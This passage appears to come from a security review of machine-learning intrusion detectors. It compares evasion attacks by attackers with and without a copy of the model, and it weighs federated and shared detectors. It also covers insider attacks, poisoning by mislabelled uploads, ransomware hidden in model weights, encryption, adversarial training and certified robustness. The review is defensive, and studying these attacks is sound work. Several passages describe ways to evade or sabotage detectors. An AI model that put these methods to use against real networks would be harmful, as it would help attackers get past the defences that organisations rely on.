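The bigger problem is that the ensemble trained on 820,903 altered flows made by the same eight attacks, with the same settings, against the same surrogate. It learned to sort traffic into normal, attack and adversarial. A separate classifier was 97% accurate at identifying which of the eight attacks had produced a flow. The attacks evidently leave recognisable patterns, and the ensemble may have learned those patterns instead of becoming harder to fool in general. Alatawi doesn't claim that the ensemble is guaranteed to withstand every attack. Nobody has tested it against an unfamiliar attack, or against an attacker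 who has a copy of it.

### The same detectors, with and without the model

*Assessing the Resilience of Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems to Adversarial Manipulation*, from June 2025, comes closest to measuring the harm of a leak. It compares three attackers against the same six neural detectors, which look for forged messages on the CAN bus, the network a car's control units share. The white-box attacker has the detector itself. The grey-box attacker has its training data and uses a different model as a surrogate. The black-box attacker trains a surrogate on separate data from the same kind of car.

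The table gives the average drop in detection, in percentage points. The second and third attacks are variants of PGD's repeated gradient steps.

| Attack | White-box | Grey-box | Black-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 30.9 | 10.4 | 10.4 |
| Steps with a limited straight-line distance | 20.1 | 5.7 | 5.2 |
| Steps that shrink over time | 7.8 | 0.8 | 2.0 |

The strongest attack did three times as much damage when the attacker had the model, but having only the training data made no difference on average. The researchers concluded that access to the data alone is closer to knowing nothing than to knowing the model. One detector, which predicts each message from earlier ones, normally caught 89% of messages with random contents. An attacker with its weights reduced that to 29%, while an attacker using a surrogate of the same design, trained on other data, reduced it to 68%.

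The researchers also found no clear benefit from copying the detector's design without its data, but their detailed results for one simulated attack, which gradually lowers a signal to its minimum, suggest there is one. For three detectors, the two stronger methods reduced detection of this attack by 34 to 42 points when the surrogate had the same design as the detector, and by 16 to 22 points when it was a different model of a similar kind.

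In a few transferred attacks, an attacker without the model made forged messages easier to detect by altering them. The researchers suggest that a poorly aimed change can make a message stand out. But detection sometimes rose even where the average change was close to zero, so something else may have contributed.

The differences were much larger than average for the two attacks that came from a real car. For forged engine speeds, changes computed on a surrogate of the simplest detector type reduced the detection rates of four other detectors from 100% to 15%, even when the surrogate was trained on separate data. One of those four still caught 99% when the attacker used its own gradients, so the surrogate's gradients worked better here than the detector's own. For forged gear positions, the same surrogate reduced the four detection rates to 17% when trained on the original data but had no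 effect when trained on separate data. The researchers think the nearly constant signals in these recordings made detection unusually simple. A white-box result can evidently understate what an attacker could do, because a gradient attack may fail to find evasive inputs that exist.

These figures are for messages in a car, where the attacker directly controls the content of each forged message. Traffic on a company network is more varied, and the three-to-one ratio may not hold there.

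### Encrypted DNS

Infected machines can hide their command traffic in DNS lookups, and encryption now conceals the names they look up. *Evaluating White-Box Adversarial Attacks on Encrypted DGA and DNS Tunneling Detection* (Elizalde, AlSabeh and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks on two detectors for such traffic: a small neural network and a random forest of five trees. Both used 16 features from the first 16 packets of a connection. The attacker had a copy of the neural network and tried to make malicious connections look like normal encrypted lookups or other encrypted web traffic.

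PGD got 99.9% of altered connections past the neural network when they imitated web traffic and 92.3% when they imitated normal lookups. On the random forest, at most about 80% of altered connections passed as web traffic and 30% to 35% as normal lookups. How far the success rate fell without the right model therefore depended heavily on what the attacker was imitating. An attacker who only wants to avoid an alert would imitate web traffic, which was easier.

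None of the altered connections met all the conditions for real traffic. Each broke about five conditions on average, most often the rule that the packets from the two sides must add up to 16. Elizalde and colleagues then used a second neural network, trained on real connections, to make the changes more realistic. PGD's success on the original detector fell to 52.5% for normal lookups and 20.7% for web traffic, and the connections still broke more than three conditions each. The 80% figure therefore applies only to altered lists of numbers, and the success rate for traffic that someone could send is unknown.

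### How much the model adds

The results are easiest to compare by what the attacker knows. Each column uses a different measure of success, so figures should only be compared within a column. The car figures are for DeepFool, and the DNS figures are for PGD.

| What the attacker has | Car messages: fall in detection | Flow records: altered attacks missed | Encrypted DNS, posing as web traffic | Encrypted DNS, posing as normal lookups |
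|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model | 30.9 points | About 82% | 99.9% | 92.3% |
| The same features and similar or identical training data | 10.4 points | About 54% | Up to about 80% | 30–35% |
| Separate data from the same source | 10.4 points | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

Only the car column compares attacks on the same detectors. In the others, the first row covers attacks on the neural network and the second covers attacks on different models. Those models may be harder to fool even with a copy, which would explain some of the gap between the rows. No column includes an attacker who has to guess the features, although outsiders usually have to. Han and colleagues' attack on Kitsune was about a third less successful when the attacker had to guess them. Part of a leaked detector's value to an attacker may therefore be its feature code, which the attacker could also get from a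 research paper or a manual.

The success rates also don't reflect the private testing that a copy allows. When 54% of transferred flows evade a detector, an attacker without a copy doesn't know which ones will, whereas an attacker with a copy can test them first and send only those that pass. This matters most for attacks that need several flows. If each flow has an independent 54% chance of passing, a five-flow attack gets through completely less than 5% of the time. In practice, similar flows tend to pass or fail together, so the advantage of having a copy would be smaller.

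A copy therefore helps an attacker most when an organisation built the detector itself, keeps its alerts private, and uses features or data that outsiders can't easily imitate. It also helps a lot when the attacker has only one chance, because they can't use a surrogate to confirm that the attack will work.

A copy of the model adds much less when the attacker can buy the same product and test it at home, or when the detector returns its scores. It also adds much less when many models have learned the same shortcut, as Preuveneers and Joosen's tree and forest probably did by relying on the size of the web reply. An attacker may not need the model if crude changes work, as when Novo and Morla made every malicious flow much longer. If a detector resists even an attacker who has the model, as Zaro's trees did within the limits of that test, a leak does little to help evasion.

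## What defenders gain from a common model, and the weakness they then share

Organisations accept the risk of a leak because a shared model can pass on what one of them has learned. It might help a company recognise a botnet (a group of infected machines under one controller) when only another company has faced one before. Supporters also expect sharing models to keep raw traffic private, to remain useful for longer than sharing a list of addresses, and to help organisations too small to train a detector. Researchers have often measured the effect on detection, though sometimes in ways that exaggerate it. The claims about lasting usefulness and help for small organisations rest mostly on argument.

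### What a site misses on its own

Apruzzese, Pajola and Conti (2022), in *The Cross-evaluation of Machine Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, treated staged datasets as if each came from a separate organisation. For each organisation, they trained one random forest per attack type in its data, using its own benign traffic. They also tested these forests on the other organisations' attacks. Finally, they gave each organisation the others' attack flows and trained extra forests to recognise them. The table gives some of the F1 scores.

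| Organisation | Attacks | Own attacks only | Everyone's attacks | Everyone's attacks, after borrowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTU-13 | Botnets | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| CTU-13 | Denial of service | None in its data | 0.38 | 0.999 |
| UNSW-NB15 | Denial of service | 0.91 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| ToN-IoT | Botnets | None in its data | 0.82 | 0.997 |

The CTU-13 detectors did badly on denial-of-service attacks because botnets were the only attacks in their training data. But the ToN-IoT detectors did fairly well on botnets without having been trained on any. Borrowing raised every score in the table to about 0.99 and kept false positives below 0.1% for most of the organisations.

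The experiment probably overstates what borrowing would achieve. It sent each flow to the forest best suited to it, which a real operator couldn't do without already knowing what the flow was. After borrowing, the UNSW-NB15 organisation had 36 forests. If it ran all of them on every flow and each independently flagged 0.1% of benign flows, about 3.5% of benign flows would raise an alert, or some 35,000 false alerts on the million-flow network.

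The borrowed attacks also came from other machines, and in half the tests from other recording software. A forest can therefore score well by learning to tell the two networks apart. Apruzzese, Pajola and Conti checked for this by comparing detectors for one botnet, Rbot, on four networks. The most important features differed between detectors, so the researchers couldn't rule it out. A better test would be to infect a machine on the organisation's own network with Rbot and see whether a detector trained on the borrowed attacks catches it. They couldn't do that because they didn't run the networks, and Rbot's control servers no longer existed.

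In this experiment, the organisations shared attack flows but not models. Each trained against its own benign traffic, so each had its own detector. Organisations may therefore get some of the benefit of sharing without a common model that an attacker could steal.

### Moving a finished detector

An organisation that receives a finished detector faces a harder problem, because its normal traffic also differs from the traffic the detector learned from. In Atif and Ali's comparison, XGBoost trained on UNSW-NB15 reached an F1 of 0.81 on the 2018 dataset, but it raised many false alarms. In the other direction, its F1 was 0.07 and it caught only 3.9% of attacks, while their language model caught 3.2%.

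Atif and Ali suggest that a model trained on the 2018 dataset learns to look for large amounts of traffic, since most of the attacks in it are floods or password guessing. The attacks in UNSW-NB15 are quieter. Atif and Ali didn't test this explanation, but an earlier result fits it. In Sarhan, Layeghy and colleagues' *A Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing Scheme based on Federated Learning* (2021), a neural network trained on BoT-IoT, where two of the four attack types are floods, caught 4.2% of the attacks in UNSW-NB15. One trained on UNSW-NB15 caught 91.7% of those in BoT-IoT, though it also flagged 19% of the benign flows. Both studies use UNSW-NB15, so the pattern may be due more to that dataset than to floods.

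Mismatched records explain some of these failures. *Assessing Generalisation Capability of Machine Learning Models for Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports very weak results when models moved between UNSW-NB15 and ToN-IoT, but the two datasets shared only seven features. Organisations could fix that mismatch by agreeing on a format, but this wouldn't be enough, because models still transferred poorly between Atif and Ali's two datasets, which had identical features. A review of earlier work in *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks* (2026) describes the same problem in industrial networks, with F1 losses of up to 30 percentage points.

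*NetAgent* (2026) instead uses an AI agent that looks up what is known about an attack, plans its analysis, and chooses tools to examine the traffic. In a test of web-attack detection on a network the system hadn't learned from, it kept working while all the rival detectors failed. Written knowledge about attacks may therefore transfer better to new networks than a boundary between feature vectors, although an agent probably takes far more computation per flow than a small classifier.

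### Training one model together

Federated learning avoids some of this problem because the model learns from every participant's traffic. In *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) call it "cross-silo" when the participants are organisations rather than phones or other devices. It typically involves 2 to 100 participants.

In each round, the server usually combines the participants' models by federated averaging. If participant k has nₖ training examples and arrives at weights wₖ, the new common weights are

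w = Σ (nₖ / n) · wₖ

where n is the total number of examples. Suppose one organisation has 3,000 flows and its training moves a weight to 0.8, while another has 1,000 flows and arrives at 0.4. The common weight becomes 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.7. The server sends this back to both organisations, and the next round begins.

Sarhan and colleagues tried this with two imaginary organisations, one holding the UNSW-NB15 flows and the other the BoT-IoT flows. The table gives their results for an ordinary neural network after ten rounds.

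| Training data | UNSW-NB15: attacks caught | UNSW-NB15: false positives | BoT-IoT: attacks caught | BoT-IoT: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The other network's only | 4.2% | 1.5% | 91.7% | 19.3% |
| Both, by federated learning | 94.8% | 4.7% | 94.2% | 5.7% |
| Both, pooled in one place | 99.4% | 0.7% | 94.0% | 6.3% |

The 4.2% in the first row comes from a model trained only on the other network's traffic. Sarhan and colleagues present it as the case of an organisation that doesn't share, but such an organisation would train on its own traffic, so the rise to 94.8% may overstate the gain from sharing. A fairer comparison might be Atif and Ali's XGBoost model, which was trained on the same version of UNSW-NB15. It caught nearly every attack and flagged about 0.6% of benign flows. The federated model flagged 4.7%, which on the million-flow network would mean about 47,000 false alerts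 instead of 6,000. The two models are of different kinds, so this doesn't prove that joining made things worse, but the experiment gives no evidence that an organisation with good data would benefit.

*PVBRF-ID* (2026), which describes a federated detector for oilfield networks, compares this common model with models that sites trained on their own data. It reports macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for all types of traffic, which gives rare attacks as much weight as frequent ones. Macro-F1 was 0.536 for the separate models, 0.706 for the common model and 0.716 when the researchers pooled the data. The gain came mostly from attacks that a single site rarely sees. For example, the common model caught 61% of password attacks, compared with 38% for one site's own model.

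*Hierarchical Personalized Federated Learning for Fine-Grained Intrusion Detection* (Azad, 2026) found a much smaller gain. On other participants' traffic, micro-F1 was 0.929 for a federated method and 0.914 for models trained alone. Micro-F1 counts every flow equally, so rare attacks hardly affect it. If 990 of 1,000 flows are of a common type and a model misses all ten of the rare type, its micro-F1 is 0.99 but its macro-F1 is only about 0.50. The choice of score may therefore explain some of the difference between the two studies.

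*PROTEAN* (2025) reports the most dramatic figures. Its participants share a model along with prototypes, which are compact summaries of how the model represents each type of traffic. Before sharing, participants had 0% accuracy on attack types missing from their own data. Afterwards they could detect all types. The 0% is partly a result of how the test works, because a classifier can't assign a label it has never learned. It might still have classified the traffic as some other attack and raised an alert.

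Azad and *PROTEAN* both divided single datasets among simulated participants. Sarhan and colleagues criticise this practice because all the traffic then comes from one network, whereas real organisations have separate networks. The participants in such a test differ in which attacks they have seen, but much less in their normal traffic. The gains in detecting rare attacks are believable, but they might be smaller if a hospital and a factory shared a model.

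Keeping the packets local does not make them fully private either. Chen and colleagues reconstructed flows from the updates that participants send, and found that existing defences gave little protection. Participants can also send corrupted updates to sabotage the common detector, as *BRFID* (2026) describes.

### Exchanging models of abnormal traffic

Defenders can also help each other without sharing their models of normal traffic. In *Casting out Demons* (2008), Gabriela Cretu and colleagues argued that these models "cannot be meaningfully shared" because they are unique to each site, though she and a different group had proposed two years earlier that devices merge them. The 2008 paper instead had sites exchange models of abnormal traffic to clean each other's training data.

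Cleaning was necessary because an anomaly detector treats everything in its training data as normal, including any attacks. When Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues trained Anagram on uncleaned traffic to three real servers, it caught none of the attacks in the test traffic, because the training traffic contained attacks of the same kind.

A site can use their first remedy without a partner. They divided 300 hours of traffic into 100 three-hour slices and trained a small model on each. They then tested every packet in another 100 hours of training traffic against all the models. Most attacks last only a short time, so a given attack appears in only a few slices, and the models from the other slices flag it as abnormal. The site removes packets that enough of the models flag, trains its detector on the rest, and uses the removed packets to build a separate model of abnormal traffic. After this cleaning,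 Anagram detected every attack and flagged between 0.10% and 0.34% of normal packets.

An attacker can defeat the vote by continuing the attack until it appears in every slice of a site's training data. The attack then looks normal at that site, but other sites may have noticed it. The researchers simulated this by putting one attack in all of one server's training data, while two other servers stayed clean and sent it their abnormal models.

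They tried two ways of using these models. The faster method deletes from the site's normal model every byte sequence that also appears in a partner's abnormal model. Suppose the normal model contains sequences A, B, C and X, of which X belongs to an attack, and the partner's abnormal model contains C and X. Deleting both removes the attack sequence, but C may be ordinary at this site, in which case it will now raise false alarms. The slower method removes the training packets that a partner's model classifies as abnormal, then retrains the site's model.

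| Server | Attacks caught, before help | After help, either method | False positives, before | Quick method | Slower method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| www1 | 45% | 100% | 0.10% | 0.24% | 0.10% |
| www | 52% | 100% | 0.27% | 0.71% | 0.26% |
| lists | 48% | 100% | 0.25% | 0.48% | 0.10% |

The quick method took less than half a minute per server and the slower one took between 11 and 33 minutes, but having far fewer false alarms seems well worth the extra time.

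The 100% depends on the test setup. The partners had always identified the attack, and the test traffic contained only 70 to 99 attack packets per server, all from four attacks on the same forum software. If an attacker had kept attacking all three servers, no partner could have helped. Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues think this would take too many resources, though a worm that spreads everywhere for weeks might do it without planning.

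This kind of exchange gives an attacker less useful information than a shared detector does. A stolen abnormal model shows which attacks a site has noticed, and perhaps some unusual but harmless traffic. It doesn't describe the normal traffic an attacker would have to imitate, which still differs from site to site.

### Indicators that expire and sites that can't train

A list of malicious addresses becomes useless when the attacker moves to new ones. Sarhan and colleagues argue that a learned detector should last longer because it recognises behaviour, but they didn't measure how long it lasts. The argument fails if the detector has learned something as easy to change as an address, such as the reply size that Preuveneers and Joosen's decision tree relied on. A fair test would compare a model with a list of indicators from the same day by counting how many attacks each still catches months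 later.

Sharing a model could help small organisations because labelling data takes a lot of work. Someone has to decide which flows are attacks, and Apruzzese, Pajola and Conti cite an estimate that a company can label only 80 malware samples a day. Sarhan and colleagues expect federated learning to help because each participant would need to contribute only a little data. Their experiment doesn't test this, since it drew on datasets of 2.4 million and 37.8 million flows.

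A federated participant also needs labelled traffic and someone to run the training. Only a finished detector removes that work, but finished detectors often fail on a new network. A small organisation might do better to record its own benign traffic and borrow examples of attacks. Apruzzese, Pajola and Conti tested this for organisations with no attack data of their own and got F1 scores of almost 0.99 or higher throughout. They warn that scores this high need investigation, because the detectors may have learned to recognise the networks the attacks came from.

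### An insider with the common weights

In ordinary federated learning, every participant receives the finished model, so a dishonest one doesn't have to steal it. *Characterizing Internal Evasion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Kim, Madaan and colleagues, 2023) measured what such a participant could do with the model, using images and news articles rather than network traffic. The attacker follows the rules during training, so the others have nothing to detect at that stage. It then uses its own copy of the model to prepare inputs that fool the other participants' models.

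Kim and colleagues divided each dataset unevenly among 40 participants and compared three arrangements, in which participants shared one common model, trained separate models, or trained personalised models that were related but not identical. The attacker used ten steps of PGD. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories.

| Arrangement | No attack | Attack by a participant | Attack by an outsider |
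|---|---|---|---|
| One common model | 0.93 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Separate models | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| Personalised models | 0.76 | 0.13 | 0.21 |

The common model was by far the most accurate without an attack, but useless under one. Separate models lost little accuracy under attack, but their accuracy was already low. On the news articles, separate models were more accurate than the common model both without an attack (0.79 against 0.61) and when a participant attacked (0.23 against 0.00). Sharing can thus reduce accuracy as well as robustness, perhaps when participants' data differ a lot.

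On CIFAR-10, an outsider who trained a stand-in by the same method as the common model fooled that model almost as often as a participant did. The stand-in was probably a much closer match than most outsiders could make. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the common model's accuracy was 0.13 against the outsider and 0.00 against the participant.

In Kim and colleagues' method for personalising models, all participants train three component models together, and each participant combines them with its own weights. If the components score a flow 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2, a bank with weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 calculates a score of 0.73, while a factory with weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 calculates 0.33. With a threshold of 0.5, the bank raises an alert and the factory doesn't. An attacker who tests the flow inside the factory therefore learns little about the bank's model.

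But the attacker also has the three components. If they can find a flow that scores below 0.5 on all three, it will pass every participant's detector, whatever the weights, because a weighted average can't exceed the highest score in it. Kim and colleagues tested something similar with images, and attacks on the personalised models were more successful when up to three participants combined their changes to an image.

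Their defence, pFedDef, adds adversarial training to the personalised models. Participants with spare computing power generate extra adversarial examples to make up for those without it. The next table compares pFedDef with adversarial training of one common model.

| Data | Arrangement | No attack | Attack by a participant | Attack by an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Common model | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.77 |
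| CIFAR-10 | pFedDef | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| CelebA | Common model | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.69 |
| CelebA | pFedDef | 0.78 | 0.35 | 0.61 |

On CIFAR-10, pFedDef raised accuracy under a participant's attack from 0.30 to 0.48, so more than half the inputs still fooled the models. It also lowered accuracy on ordinary inputs by 14 percentage points, though it caused no such drop on CelebA.

The first row may matter more for the question of leaks. Adversarial training made the common model almost immune to the outsider's attacks but much less so to the participant's, and the gap between them grew from 2 points to 47. A copy of the model therefore helped an attacker most after the defenders had hardened it. If the outsider's stand-in was still an ordinary model, as in the first test, hardening the stand-in too might have closed part of the gap.

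### How far this applies to traffic

The figure of 0.00 doesn't necessarily apply to intrusion detection, because the attacker in that test could change every pixel, whereas altered packets must still follow a protocol and carry out the attack. Zaro's tree-based detectors caught at least 98.8% of altered flows even when the attacker had the model, though that test had limits. The study of car networks, where access to the model tripled the damage of the strongest attack, is closer to intrusion detection but didn't involve federated learning.

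The September 2026 survey *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* lists only Kim and colleagues' three datasets for attacks of this kind. In *Rethinking the Transferable Adversarial Attacks and Robust Defense in Federated Learning*, Xiong, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) also study how adversarial examples pass between participants' models and relate this to differences in the participants' data. The nearest test on network traffic is probably Chen and colleagues', but their attacker used the updates participants sent during training, not the finished common model.

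It is also unclear whether federated training itself makes a model easier to fool. Two studies disagree, and neither settles the question for intrusion detectors. In *Federated Learning for Anomaly Detection in Energy Consumption Data* (2025), FGSM and PGD attacks succeeded more often against a federated model than against one trained on pooled data. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Federated Learning* (2023) reports that a federated model was harder to fool than one trained on pooled data when attacks were prepared on a substitute model, and attributes this to averaging and to the variety of the participants' data. Even so, attackers with only 3% of that data succeeded more than 80% of the time.

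### Twenty networks and one evasion

Even if a common model is no easier to evade than separate ones, it fails on every network at once. Suppose an attacker sends the same disguised attack to 20 networks, and each detector has a 30% chance of missing it. If the detectors fail independently, the number that miss it follows a binomial distribution. If all 20 run the same model with the same threshold, and the traffic reaches each of them unchanged, either all of them miss the attack or none do.

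| | Independent detectors | One common detector |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of networks lost | 6 | 6 |
| Chance of losing none | 0.08% | 70% |
| Chance of losing 10 or more | About 5% | 30% |
| Chance of losing all 20 | About 1 in 29 billion | 30% |

The average evasion rate is the same in both situations, so a study that reports only that rate can't distinguish them. Which one is worse depends on whether the networks can make up for each other's failures. If they belong to hospitals that can take in each other's patients, losing six is bad, but losing all 20 is a disaster. If they all hold copies of the same secret, the attacker needs only one failure, and the common detector is safer because it gives a 70% chance that no network fails.

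Real detectors fall somewhere in between, since separate models can learn the same shortcut. Preuveneers and Joosen's tree and forest both missed the same altered attack. If ρ is the correlation between the failures of any two detectors, n the number of networks and p the chance that each fails, then

variance of the number lost = n · p · (1 − p) · [1 + (n − 1) · ρ]

For the 20 networks, the standard deviation is 2.0 when ρ is 0, 6.6 when it is 0.5, and 9.2 when it is 1. Organisations that train separately on the same public dataset may therefore get much less protection from their differences than they expect.

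A common model may also be a better detector. If exchange lowers the chance of a miss from 30% to 20%, the average number of networks lost drops from six to four, but there is still a one-in-five chance of losing all 20 together. The calculation assumes that the attacker sends the traffic without knowing whether it will pass. An attacker with a copy of the model can test versions offline until one passes, which could push the chance of a miss towards 100% for every network that runs the model.

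Separate detectors also help after the attack begins. With 20 independent detectors, at least one will almost certainly raise an alert, and its owner can send the attacker's address to the other 19. With a common detector, there is a 30% chance that no detector raises an alert, in which case nobody can send a warning.

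## Protecting exchanged models and hardening them

Organisations that exchange detectors can try to keep the models away from attackers and to make them hard to evade even for someone who has a copy. They also have to protect themselves from each other's files, because a platform for exchanging models is a way into every network that uses it.

### Malicious files and false "false positives"

Opening a model file can be enough to infect a computer. Dark Reading's *Machine Learning Models* describes a 2022 demonstration by researchers at the security firm HiddenLayer, who hid ransomware in a neural network. They replaced the last few bits of each weight in one layer with pieces of the ransomware, which hardly changed the weights. They also put a short script at the start of the file. The file used Pickle, so loading the model ran the script, which reassembled the ransomware in memory. The model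 lost no visible accuracy, so testing only its predictions would not have revealed the ransomware.

The most direct protection is a format that can't contain code. A decision tree with two comparisons fits in a few lines of JSON, one of the formats that Preuveneers and Joosen's template accepts. Larger models need more complicated files, and the HiddenLayer team showed how to extend the attack to other popular machine-learning libraries. The team recommended scanning models for malicious code and opening them first on an isolated machine.

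An attacker can also tamper with a model without adding any code. The KU Leuven tree classifies a flow as benign if the server's reply exceeds 935 bytes. Changing that number to 500 lets through every flood with replies above 500 bytes, and the file still loads safely. The template includes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file does, but an attacker who can replace the file may be able to replace the hash beside it. A digital signature is harder to fake because it requires the owner's private key. Neither a hash nor a signature helps if the owner is dishonest or if the attacker altered the model before the owner signed it.

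Recipients therefore have to test the model too. Preuveneers and Joosen extended Cortex, a program for analysing security incidents, to measure a model's accuracy on the recipient's own data and test the model against known adversarial examples. These tests would expose the altered tree if the test data included a suitable flood. They would probably miss a model trained to pass any flow with a rare pattern known only to the saboteur, like the one Nassiri and colleagues planted in a detector's context.

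Attackers could also exploit the data that members contribute. If a shared autoencoder raises a false alarm, a member can upload the recorded packets so that others can retrain the model on them. Preuveneers and Joosen point out that an attacker could upload malicious traffic and claim that it was a false positive. An autoencoder trained on this traffic learns to reconstruct it accurately, so its reconstruction error falls below the threshold and similar attacks pass undetected. An attacker could also submit harmless traffic as a missed attack, which would teach a classifier to raise false alarms.

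Other members can tag a suspicious recording as poisoning, but somebody has to notice it first. A second analyst could examine the packets before anyone trains on them, and the group could retrain a copy of the model and test it on known attacks before using it. The group should check recall for each type of attack separately, because the overall figure may barely change. If 20 of 10,000 test attacks belong to the type that the saboteur wants to protect, missing all 20 lowers overall recall by only 0.2 percentage points. The group can't run this check for an attack that nobody else has seen. For federated learning, Preuveneers and other colleagues had earlier proposed recording model updates on a blockchain, so that other members can hold a saboteur accountable afterwards.

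### Encrypting models in MISP

MISP's own settings control which organisations receive a model, but someone who broke into a MISP server could read whatever it stored. Preuveneers and Joosen therefore added ciphertext-policy attribute-based encryption (CP-ABE). With this method, the owner specifies what kind of person may open a file and doesn't need a separate key for every recipient. It works as follows:

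1. The software encrypts the model with a random key, using the standard cipher AES.
2. The owner writes a policy, for example "any analyst, or Charlie at Company123".
3. CP-ABE encrypts the AES key under this policy. The encrypted key and the encrypted model then travel between servers together.
4. A member logs in to a system that stores their role, name and organisation, and gets a private key derived from these attributes.
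5. If the attributes satisfy the policy, the private key unlocks the AES key, which unlocks the model.

Decryption took less than 50 milliseconds in total. Turning one small recording into features took much longer, about 296 milliseconds with Zeek and 695 with CICFlowMeter. The encrypted models were about 35% larger than the originals, but most of the increase came from how MISP stores any attachment, and encryption added only 2–3%. These figures are for autoencoders of around 180,000 bytes. The policy and encrypted key add a few kilobytes whatever the model's size, so they would be larger than the 1,713-byte tree.

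The encryption protects stored models, but an authorised member has to decrypt a model to use it and can then copy it. An attacker who steals a member's password can do the same. Preuveneers and Joosen note that the attacker could leak only the AES key, which makes it harder to tell whose account was used. Changing the policy later doesn't protect a copy that someone has already decrypted.

Encryption also doesn't stop anyone from querying a detector in use and training an imitation of it. Preuveneers and Joosen mention PRADA, a defence that monitors the queries sent to a model and raises an alert when their distribution looks unusual. PRADA can't detect queries to a copy on the attacker's own machine.

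### Adversarial training

A hardened model should resist evasion even after a leak, unlike a detector whose protection depends on a secret key. The most common approach is adversarial training. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, give its objective in essentially this form:

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

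Here θ is the model's weights, S is the set of allowed changes, and L is the loss. The inner part represents an attacker searching for the change δ that makes the model most wrong about an example x with true label y. The outer part represents a defender adjusting the weights to reduce the loss on these altered examples. Training alternates between the two.

The earlier two-feature detector computes 3 × (packet rate) − 2 × (packet size) − 0.5, and changing each feature by 0.15 took a malicious flow from 0.7 to −0.05. Suppose training on the altered flow raises the constant from −0.5 to −0.3. The altered flow now scores 0.15 and raises an alert, and the attacker has to change each feature by more than 0.18 instead of 0.14 to avoid detection. But a harmless flow with a rate and size of 0.4 now scores 0.1 instead of −0.1, which raises a false alarm.

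Adversarial training takes 8 to 10 times as much computation as ordinary training, according to Dyrmishi and colleagues, and realistic examples take especially long to generate. For botnet traffic, an attack that respected the constraints on features took 0.95 seconds per example, while PGD, which ignored them, took 0.12. For malware files, the times were 45.3 and 0.002 seconds. At those rates, generating 100,000 malware examples would take 52 days with the realistic attack and a little over three minutes with PGD.

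Dyrmishi and colleagues tested whether unrealistic examples, which take little compute to generate, could protect a model from realistic attacks. They worked well for botnet detection but gave little or no protection for malware detection, however many were used. The botnet examples changed flows in similar directions to the realistic attack and by about as much, whereas the malware examples moved in other directions and made much smaller changes. The botnet result is encouraging for intrusion detection, but the realistic attack in that test changed features rather than producing packets.

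Other results on traffic are mixed. Alatawi reviews several studies in which adversarial training made intrusion detectors more robust and one in which it did little against FGSM. Adversarial training also helped in Alatawi's own test, but all the altered flows came from attacks on one undefended network, whereas an attacker with a copy of the hardened model would compute new ones. This may matter a lot, since in Kim and colleagues' image experiment, hardening protected the common model far better from an outsider than from a participant with a copy. Hardening also made the model less accurate on ordinary photographs. A comparable loss in an intrusion detector could mean an unmanageable number of false alarms.

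### Detecting evasive inputs

A defender can also leave the detector unchanged and add a second one that looks for signs of manipulation. Bunzel and Siwakoti built two such detectors against PANDA, the attack that converts packets into an image and changes only their timing.

Their residual detector uses the errors an autoencoder makes when it rebuilds the image:

S = (error in the timing columns) / (total error)

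It flags the packets if S is at least 0.16. In the test, it flagged 2 of 39,058 unaltered images and missed 111 of 39,058 altered ones. The consistency detector instead uses a small autoencoder trained on packet timings alone. It flagged 1 of 1,342 unaltered groups of packets and missed 19 of 1,342 altered ones.

Neither test behind these apparently excellent results used real traffic that evaded the original detector. The residual detector received images directly from the computer's memory, including some with values that no packet can store. The consistency detector received real packet files, but saving the packets had undone most of the evasion, so the original detector would probably have flagged them anyway. The false-alarm rates are also uncertain, because "clean" meant unaltered and included some ordinary attacks. For one smart light bulb, the residual detector caught only 28% of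 the altered port-scan images and 24% of the altered service-scan images.

Bunzel and Siwakoti assumed that the attacker didn't know about either detector, and they acknowledge that an attacker who did might evade both. Suppose the timing columns account for 4 of the 20 units of error. S is then 0.2, and the residual detector flags the traffic. If the attacker also uses unusual packet lengths that add 10 units of error elsewhere, S falls to about 0.13 and the traffic passes. The extra error could alert the original detector, but an attacker with copies of both detectors can search for a change that evades them.

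Many defences have failed against attackers who adapted to them. *Post-breach Recovery* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2022) cites one general technique that defeated four detection-based defences, and a separate study that broke 13 defences with an attack tailored to each. An exchange group should assume that anyone who leaks the main model will also leak any detector added to protect it.

### Certified robustness

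Certification avoids this problem by proving that no change within a stated limit can alter the model's answer, whatever the attacker knows. One method that works on large models is randomised smoothing. The defender makes many copies of a flow, adds random noise to each, runs the model on all of them and takes the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning answer has probability p, that answer can't change unless the attacker moves the flow by a straight-line distance of more than

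R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean a value must lie to exceed a share p of a bell curve. The certified distance R grows as the answers become more consistent.

Li (2026), in *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, applied randomized smoothing to two 8-billion-parameter language models that classify flows written as text. Li added noise only to features that an attacker can set directly, such as the sizes of their own packets. With σ = 0.25 and 200 noisy copies, a unanimous vote shows with 99.9% confidence that p is at least 0.966, which limits R to at most about 0.456. Li aimed to cover any change of up to 0.05 in each of these features. The 2018 dataset has 14 such features, so this requires an R of 0.05 × √14, or about 0.19.

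The table gives the share of flows that the model classified correctly with a large enough R. The last two columns show how often the method gave no answer because the vote was too close.

| Dataset | Model | Correct and certified | No answer | No answer, with noise on all features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | LLaMA3 | 69.4% | 8% | 68% |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | Qwen3 | 55.0% | 14% | 44% |
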